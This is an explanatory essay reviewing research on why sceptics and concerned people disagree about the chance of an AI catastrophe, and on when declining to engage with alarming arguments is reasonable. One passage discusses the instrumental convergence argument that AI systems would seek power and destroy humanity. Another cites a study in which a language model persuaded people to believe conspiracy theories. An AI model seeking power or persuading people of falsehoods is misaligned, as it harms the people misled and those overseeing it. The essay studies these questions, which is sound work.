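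Severe harm included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10. People who give a 30% chance of such harm are willing to consider that AI could go very badly. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." But believing that a danger is far off, as Bengio once did, may also be comforting, and the study can't rule this out.

Much of the remaining disagreement was about how to reason. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned participants from the fate of other species, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. The sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. If experts agreed by 2030 on a solution to the alignment problem that should work in theory, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate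 from 25% to 2%, while the sceptics would not change theirs.

Both groups would also pay attention to people they trusted. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate from 25% to 6%. The sceptics, too, would learn a lot from seeing their peers change their minds. Following trusted people can be sensible, since they may have found out something new, but it also makes a person's estimate depend partly on whom they trust.

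### Ignorance or resistance?

The simplest reading is that these sceptics' low estimates did not depend on ignorance of the arguments. By the end of the project they could explain them, and they still put the risk at around one in a thousand. Alexander's criticism of the tournament may be right about other participants, but it doesn't explain this group's views.

It is harder to say whether the sceptics gave the arguments proper weight. Going from 0.1% to 20% means multiplying the odds by about 250, which would take about eight independent arguments that each doubled them. The sceptics' median odds rose by a factor of only about 1.2. They may have found the arguments weak or resisted an unwelcome conclusion. They may also have taken the arguments into account during the tournament, in which case reading them again should not have changed their estimates much.

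A sceptic could ask the same about the concerned participants, who listened to the other side for eight weeks and still gave a median of 20%. If failing to move is a sign of bias, both groups have shown it. A better test would be whether people apply the same standards to welcome and unwelcome arguments. The sceptics said they distrust long chains of theory, so researchers could show them an equally theoretical argument with a reassuring conclusion, such as that AI systems will naturally become kinder as they become more intelligent, and see whether they distrust it as much. The same test would work for the concerned, who are more willing to trust theory.

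The study also doesn't show how people who avoid the subject would respond to the arguments, because such people do not volunteer to spend two months on it. The sceptics had already taken part in a long tournament on existential risk, and Rosenberg and colleagues chose them for their good reasoning and willingness to collaborate. Someone who avoids the subject might have a low estimate for a different reason, and might change it more after reading the same essays.

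### Shorter encounters with the arguments

Experiments on people less interested in the subject come closer to testing this, but they have exposed them to far less argument. Field randomly assigned each of his experts one of four texts that took less than five minutes to read. One was by Stuart Russell, whose book Bengio had read. The second was a general warning about dangerous technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and the third was a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth was an ordinary news article, used for comparison.

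Before and after reading, the experts rated their agreement with nine statements, including one that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks of AI. They became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. They found Russell's text the most convincing. Only 87 people remained for the final part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Field also did not ask for probabilities, so someone could have raised their estimate from 1% to 3% without choosing a different answer.

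The experts' comments show that some had thought about what they read. One objected that a trend on a graph does not predict the future, and that by the same logic transistors would eventually shrink below the smallest meaningful length in physics. Another said the reading offered no evidence, only drama. Field suggests that people may be defensive and may also find it hard to change their beliefs. But the experts may also have had good objections, and five minutes is not much time to answer them.

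In early 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, most of them chosen at random from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences. Gates presented the main arguments for AI risk and discussed the researchers' replies. According to *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates contacted 86 of them again five or six months later, and 82 replied. About half (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new in their work.

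These researchers had not signed up for months of study, so the result suggests that some people in the field had something to learn from the arguments. Gates thought the interviews might have had more effect on people new to AI safety, but was unsure. However, participants answered the follow-up with only a yes or no and were not asked in which direction their beliefs had changed, so a lasting effect could mean a much higher catastrophe estimate or just a clearer idea of what worried people think. Some may also have said yes out of politeness, because the interviewer sent the question.

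In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*, AI Impacts asked members of the public to rate how compelling they found a short argument and to estimate the risk before and after reading it. Every argument, including one used as a control, had an average rating between 2 and 3. The appeal to expert opinion changed people's estimates least, although campaigners often use it. A machine-written summary, PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, reports that participants who also saw counterarguments lowered their estimates more often than they raised them. Without counterarguments, it says, the average estimate rose by 1.3%. It adds that the answers depended on whether people typed a number, moved a slider or pressed a button.

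So the direction of the change depended on what else people read. Presenting only the alarming side can't show that ignorance keeps estimates low, because a one-sided text should raise estimates even if the full evidence would lower them. Likewise, lowering estimates with a reassuring text wouldn't show that worried people are ignorant.

In an earlier test, researchers showed news items and videos about extinction from AI to Americans and Dutch people, in ten surveys of 50 participants each. *Paper Summary: The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public* reports that, on one measure, between 26% and 64% of participants became more aware of the risk, depending on the item. The researchers also asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction in the next century. They counted any increase as an effect and treated a decrease the same as no change.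 This exaggerates the effect, because many people give a slightly different number when they answer the same question twice. If a third of participants raised their estimate and a third lowered it by chance, the researchers would still have counted an effect on a third of them.

People who choose to hear the arguments can give very high estimates. In March 2026, researchers surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The event included a talk and a discussion with both sides. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median estimate of 70% afterwards among the 89 people who answered both surveys. The question covered severe loss of human power as well as extinction and assumed that nothing would hold back AI development, both of which make a high answer more likely. The audience had also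 chosen to attend, so it probably included few people who avoid the subject.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, examined whether talk of extinction makes people neglect problems AI is already causing, such as biased systems, and found that it does not. Their study concerns which harms people care about, so it does not show whether studying the arguments raises low estimates of the chance of catastrophe.

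### Arguing with a chatbot

Language models could give thousands of sceptics the kind of discussion that Gates gave 97 researchers, and psychologists have already used them for conversations about conspiracy theories. *Just the Facts* (2026) builds on work by Costello and co-workers in which people talked to a model about a conspiracy theory they believed. Its experiments change one part of the conversation at a time. In one version the model has to persuade without evidence, and in another it informs people without trying to persuade them. Some participants get a single message instead of a conversation, and others discuss something irrelevant, such as whether cats are better than dogs.

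People who give an extreme answer once tend to give a more moderate one the next time, even if nobody has argued with them. A sceptic who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% one day might say 0.5% a week later. Without a comparison group, researchers could mistake this for persuasion.

If a chatbot raised sceptics' estimates of AI risk, that would also not prove they had been wrong, because the chatbot might be persuasive without having good arguments. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against it. The model could persuade people to believe the theory as well as to doubt it. Afterwards, the researchers had the model correct every false claim it had made. They could not do the same for many claims about an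 AI catastrophe, because nobody knows which are false.

Nobody seems to have published a controlled experiment of this kind on catastrophe estimates. *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* presents a chatbot designed to convince people that AI is dangerous, and users can rate how far it changed their minds. In the comments, its developer, Mikhail Samin, says that some people choose zero because they already agreed. His main worry is that people who leave a rating may not resemble other users. A useful experiment would randomly assign people to a chatbot that argues that AI is dangerous, one that argues against this, or one that talks about something else, and ask them for their probability of catastrophe before and after.

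### Did progress in AI change more minds?

In 2023, the sceptics said they would respond more to what AI systems did than to theory. Since then, AI has advanced faster than most of the tournament's participants expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examined the 38 of 172 tournament questions whose outcomes were known by then. Four were about progress in AI. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

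| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters' median forecast for the Olympiad gold was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, so a general reluctance to expect change does not explain their errors about AI. For example, they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become cheaper than it did. Wishful thinking is also unlikely to explain the errors about AI, since forecasters had little reason to dread AI doing well on a reading test.

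The institute found no clear link between how accurate people were on the settled questions and how high they put the long-term risks, with all the correlations close to zero. Across all the questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. People who underestimated progress in AI may have underestimated the danger as well, but the results only give a reason to doubt the superforecasters' view of how fast AI will improve. They do not show which group is right about catastrophe. The sceptics in the 2023 project also already expected powerful AI by 2100, so if it arrived earlier, they would still have their other reasons for a low estimate.

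The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI. In summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, it asked them how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale that runs to 10. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that superforecasters who answered both times moved from 7.50 to 7.89 on average, and experts from 7.86 to 8.06, which halved the gap between the groups. The superforecasters also came to expect some advances sooner than the experts did. Their median date for an AI that completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts.

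These people did not go through weeks of debate between the two surveys, so the change probably came more from AI's progress than from argument. But the change was in how important they expected AI to be, and people can expect enormous effects without expecting a catastrophe. About 70% of the superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of the experts.

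Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's answers from May and June 2026. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that, by 2050, an event caused by AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave 62%, and the median member of the public 35%.

The institute also asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The experts' estimates depended heavily on how fast AI improves by 2030.

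| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

As in Bengio's case, impressive new systems could make someone more worried without any new argument. A person who considered only these two scenarios and raised their probability of rapid progress from 10% to 50% would raise their risk estimate for 2100 from 2.8% to 6%.

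The institute's post gives these catastrophe estimates only for experts, so it does not show whether superforecasters have raised theirs since 2022. The AI experts in the tournament put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, which is higher than the 2026 panel's median even for rapid progress. Because they were different people answering a different question, the comparison does not show that experts have become less worried, but it gives no sign that they have become more worried.

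## When is it reasonable not to engage with an alarming argument?

Few people will spend 80 hours on the arguments about AI risk, as the sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' project did. Someone who spends no time on them may be avoiding bad news, but there are also good reasons not to engage.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of the roughly 20,000 researchers AI Impacts invited to take its 2023 survey. He read the questions and declined. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he thought many of them were written from the point of view of people who already expect doom. To answer some of them, respondents had to assume that someone will eventually build a machine that can outperform people at every task, an assumption not every AI researcher accepts. He said that almost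 any answers to these questions could support alarming conclusions.

Dietterich's refusal to take the survey does not look like fear. He had seen the questions about extinction, liked some of the others, and wanted funders to pay for careful research into each risk and benefit. His refusal also does not meet Golman and colleagues' definition of information avoidance, because a survey asks people for information instead of offering it. He gave no low estimate of his own in the article, and his complaint that most respondents were probably not analysing the risk carefully applies to low answers as much as to high ones.

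Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, ignored the same survey invitation because she rarely answers strangers who email her asking for more work. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the survey asked about human extinction without specifying how it would happen. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern.

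### Too many alarms

Most alarming claims turn out to be false, and nobody has time to investigate them all. Suppose someone comes across 200 a year, two of which are true, and examining one properly takes five hours. Examining them all would take 1,000 hours, about half a working year. Good's theorem doesn't imply that they should, because it applies only when information takes no time or money to get.

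A faster method is to spend ten minutes on each claim finding out whether well-informed people take it seriously. If this check eliminates 95% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones, about 12 claims remain, and the whole process takes about 92 hours. A claim that passes has a 15% chance of being true, up from 1%.

The claim that AI could cause a catastrophe passes this kind of check, since the median estimate in AI Impacts' survey was 5%. So the fact that most alarms turn out to be false is not enough reason to dismiss this one. But in the example, 85% of the claims that pass are still false, and Dietterich and Mitchell give reasons to doubt how well the survey represents expert opinion.

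How much checking a claim deserves also depends on what is at stake. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. One way to make this precise is to say that a claim is worth examining if

p × h × L > C

where p is the probability that the danger is real, h is the chance that examining the claim would help to prevent the harm, L is the size of the harm and C is the cost of examining it. For human extinction, L is enormous, so a government could justify a serious investigation even if p were one in ten thousand. For a private individual, h may be so close to zero that the arguments are not worth an evening.

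Price's principle concerns when to ignore a danger, not how likely the danger is, so someone can support precautions against an AI catastrophe while putting its probability at 0.5%. The principle needs a limit, because otherwise anyone could demand attention by describing a terrible enough disaster. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger threatens to cause unimaginable harm unless you hand over your wallet. The harm is so great that even a minute chance he is telling the truth seems to justify paying, yet almost nobody thinks you should pay.

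### Arguments a reader cannot judge

Scott Alexander, who criticised the 2022 tournament, gives a reason for declining that applies even to people with plenty of time. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, a Slate Star Codex essay first published in 2013, he recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who wrote a rival history of the ancient world. Alexander found the book obviously correct, then the rebuttals, then the replies to the rebuttals, and so on for several more rounds. The cycle ended when he read other eccentric historians, some of them almost as persuasive, whose theories contradicted one another. Since they could not all be right, he concluded that he was a poor judge of arguments about ancient history. He now accepts what professors of archaeology say and ignores arguments to the contrary.

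It can be reasonable not to engage with an alarming argument if a false argument would convince the reader as often as a true one. Being convinced would then be no evidence that the danger is real, so the reader should keep their prior estimate. Suppose a reader gives a danger a 20% chance of being real, and would find the argument for it convincing 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it were not. Being convinced should raise their estimate only to 27%. If both figures were 90%, the estimate should stay at 20%.

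The philosopher Jeremy Fantl reaches a similar conclusion in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2024). He argues that people sometimes should not be open-minded towards an argument, by which he means willing to become less confident in their own view when every step seems compelling and they can't find a flaw. The ancient philosopher Zeno argued that nothing moves, and someone who can't find his mistake should still believe in motion. Fantl thinks the same can be true of controversial subjects such as vaccination and global warming. Amateurs should expect to miss the flaw in a clever argument on a technical subject, so failing to find one is only weak evidence that the argument is right. An expert's failure to find one would be stronger evidence.

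In *Let Me Think About It More*, Ballantyne (2024) agrees that a reader can dismiss an article by industry-funded scientists who deny that smoking causes cancer, even if the reader can't see what is wrong with it. But he thinks the reader is justified because they know that experts agree about smoking and that the scientists have a motive to mislead. Fantl also allows people to rely on their sense that something is obviously true or false. Ballantyne replies that amateurs' sense of what is obvious is unreliable on technical subjects because they have seen too little of the evidence. He also asks why people who might have had to change their minds after studying should be entitled to stay confident just because they did not study.

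Fantl answers that an amateur can presume an expert would find the flaw. But he accepts that an amateur who learns that an expert could not find it may no longer be entitled to dismiss the argument. His defence is much weaker for AI than for ancient history, because experts have studied the arguments for an AI catastrophe and disagree about whether they succeed.

Alexander's reasoning doesn't support a very low estimate either. Ignoring an argument means keeping your prior, so someone who starts at 20% stays at 20%. Alexander says he would refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that someone with a clever new theory of the Bronze Age was right, but his prior for the theory is close to zero only because historians agree that such theories are wrong. He doesn't treat AI this way, and his own estimate of the risk is about 33%. He also thinks society needs some people who follow arguments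 wherever they lead, although they are more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, because nobody else will notice when a basic belief is wrong.

### Who writes the arguments

People who find a danger convincing have more reason to write about it than people who find it silly. Suppose 100 experts consider an argument. Ten are convinced and each write a book, while the other 90 go back to their own work. Someone who looks into the subject will find ten thoughtful books supporting the argument and none against it.

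The literature on AI risk has been somewhat unbalanced. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2026), in *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk*, write that sceptics' views have had extensive media coverage but little rigorous academic treatment. The popular debate is not much more balanced. According to Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023), the rival camps usually promote their own views without acknowledging the alternatives.

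A reader who takes the ten books at face value may end up with a worse estimate of the risk than someone who reads nothing, because reading only alarming reports makes an estimate too high. But a reader who knows how the books came about can adjust for this or look for critics. Surveys are one way to find out what the 90 silent experts think, though if busy or sceptical researchers decline to answer, as Mitchell and Dietterich did, the published results may make experts look more worried than they are.

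### When knowing can only hurt

In medical ethics, patients have a right not to know, which is particularly important in genetics. The Council of Europe's 1997 convention on human rights and biomedicine requires respect for the wishes of people who don't want information about their own health. The case for this right is strongest when nobody can act on the result, as with Huntington's disease.

Most people can do little about an AI catastrophe, so reading about it may bring them only worry, and it isn't irrational for them to spend the evening with their children instead. But the right not to know is weaker when a person's ignorance endangers others, as it can when someone avoids an HIV test. A retired teacher can ignore the arguments about AI with few consequences for anyone else, but an engineer who trains the most powerful systems, or a minister who regulates them, has a much weaker right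 to do so.

The right not to know a test result also doesn't make a person's guess about it accurate. Participants in the Huntington's study who said they had no risk despite near-certain signs of the disease were entitled to refuse the test, but their estimate was wrong.

### Knowing that the evidence must be misleading

Some people will say that they needn't look at the evidence for an AI catastrophe because they know that there won't be one. In a 1972 lecture, the philosopher Saul Kripke presented an argument that seems to support them. Borges (2015), in *On synchronic dogmatism*, applies it to a bicycle:

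1. A man knows that his bicycle is in his back garden.
2. If it is there, any evidence that it isn't there is misleading, because it points to something false.
3. So he knows that any such evidence is misleading.
4. He wants above all to avoid believing something false.
5. So he should decide now to ignore any such evidence.

Suppose a neighbour then tells him that she can't see the bicycle, and the police call to say they have found it on the edge of town with his phone number on it. It would be ridiculous to ignore them. Philosophers call this the dogmatism paradox, because each step of his reasoning looks reasonable but the conclusion does not. Yablo (2013), in *Review of Philosophical Troubles*, compares the man's resolution to ignore such evidence to tying himself to the mast, and notes that Kripke did not try to solve the paradox.

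The philosopher Gilbert Harman answered that new evidence can destroy knowledge. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone has stolen the bicycle, and the police are 10,000 times as likely to make this call if the bicycle has been stolen as if it hasn't. After the call, the chance of theft is about 91%. The man no longer knows where his bicycle is, so he can't know that the evidence is misleading.

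Borges thinks this does not go far enough, because it doesn't explain what is wrong with deciding beforehand to ignore the call. On his account, a person is entitled to dismiss evidence against something they know only if they also know that they know it.

Others accept Kripke's conclusion but limit its use. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) compares the man to an airport guard who knows that a passenger is carrying nothing dangerous, and so does not need to screen him. Guards rarely know this without screening, and a general policy of ignoring contrary evidence is unwise because many of our beliefs are false. Fantl also accepts the conclusion, but compares it to the rule that it is safe to fire an empty gun, which is true but dangerous to someone who wrongly believes the gun is empty.

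Kripke's argument doesn't help people who think an AI catastrophe is unlikely, because it applies only to people who know that their view is true. Someone who puts the risk at 1% doesn't claim to know that a catastrophe won't happen. By their own estimate, there is a 1% chance that evidence for the danger supports a true conclusion. Only someone who has ruled out a catastrophe could use the argument, and they would still have to show that they know it won't happen. Someone who is 99% sure of a catastrophe can't use the argument to ignore reassuring evidence either.

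### Giving an estimate without reading

People who have not studied the arguments can defer to people who have, but those people disagree. The sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study ended at a median of 0.12%, and the concerned participants at 20%. A reader could combine these estimates in several ways.

| Approach | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Trust only the sceptics | 0.12% |
| Take the midpoint of the odds on a multiplicative scale | 1.7% |
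| Take the ordinary average | 10% |
| Trust only the concerned | 20% |

The ordinary average makes sense for someone who thinks that one group is right but has no idea which, while the multiplicative midpoint makes sense for someone who thinks that both groups are wrong by the same factor in opposite directions. A reader who has not studied the subject has little reason to prefer either method and would do better to say that the risk is between 0.1% and 20%. They could also give no figure.

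Deferring to others can justify a low estimate of AI risk. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, and someone might reasonably trust their record of accurate forecasts more than the arguments of AI safety researchers, although that record is weaker on progress in AI. People who choose the lowest estimate should have a reason to trust the group behind it other than its agreement with them.

People who decline to read an alarming argument should also treat their own risk estimate as tentative. Two people might both put the risk at 1%, one after months of study and the other after reading a few headlines. The second should expect a good argument to change their estimate more, though they can't predict in which direction. Someone who hasn't read the argument can reasonably say "about 1%, but I haven't looked into it," but not "0.01%, and the people who worry about this are fools."

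### Worried people who skip the sceptics

A worried person can give the same reasons for not reading sceptics. They may be short of time, or unable to spot the flaw in a clever reassuring argument. They may also say that AI companies profit from reassurance, as tobacco companies did. But in Ballantyne's example, the reader knew that experts agreed about smoking as well as that the authors had a motive. Experts disagree about AI risk, so a motive is a reason to check the work carefully, not to dismiss it.

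Sceptics make the same kind of accusation. AI Impacts has received money from organisations that support effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and increasingly focuses on the threat AI poses to humanity. Scientific American reports that some researchers think this funding influenced the survey's questions. Grace replied that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think, and that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting extinction. This funding, too, is a reason to examine the questions, as Dietterich did.

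Avoiding reassurance can also protect an identity or a career. Someone who gave up a well-paid job to work on AI safety might not want to learn that the danger is small, just as Bengio did not want to believe that his research was dangerous. It is unclear how often this happens. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the participants who were concerned about AI did engage with the sceptics, but they had volunteered for a debate.

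Worried people who want to test their view can read Swoboda and colleagues, who reconstruct and evaluate three sceptical arguments. One is that talk of extinction distracts people from the problems AI is already causing. Even if this is true, it is a reason to talk about other things, not to lower an estimate of catastrophe. Another is that there are checkpoints at which people could intervene before a catastrophe. If this argument succeeds, it should lower the estimate, because a disaster would require many separate failures.

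Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne discuss an objection to the argument that instrumental convergence would lead AI systems to seek power and destroy humanity. The objection is that an AI might want power, but not enough to destroy humanity for it. They compare such an AI to a state, which can seek power without wiping out its rivals, perhaps because it cares a little about their people. They are sympathetic to the objection, but say the exact force of instrumental convergence arguments is still under investigation.

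Suppose a worried person thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will seek power and, if it does, a 60% chance that it will cause an existential catastrophe. Their overall estimate is 30%. If the objection persuades them to lower the second figure to 20%, their overall estimate falls to 10%, although they are as sure as before that AI will seek power.

Some people who have publicly supported a warning still engage with criticism of it. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In Schneier on Security's *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, he then quoted and agreed with three critics, who argued that runaway AI was probably a long way off and that more urgent risks deserved more weight. Agreeing may have been easy for him because he had focused more on the statement's comparison with other risks than on the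 word "extinction".

Price's principle implies that ignoring a true warning about extinction is worse than ignoring a true reassurance. But selectively skipping either kind of argument makes an estimate less accurate. Needless worry also does harm, because people may give up careers they enjoy or delay useful technology.

Accusing the other side of avoidance is unlikely to persuade them. Fantl imagines a man who tells a friend, "You only believe this conspiracy theory because you've been out of work and stuck at home." The friend wants an answer to his evidence, and the conversation ends badly. A sceptic accused of denial will probably react the same way, as will a worried person accused of joining a cult. McCormick (2024), in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*, argues that when potentially harmful false beliefs are spreading, we have good reason to engage with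 at least some of the people who hold them. Many sceptics and many worried people think the other side's mistake is harmful, so both have a reason to talk.
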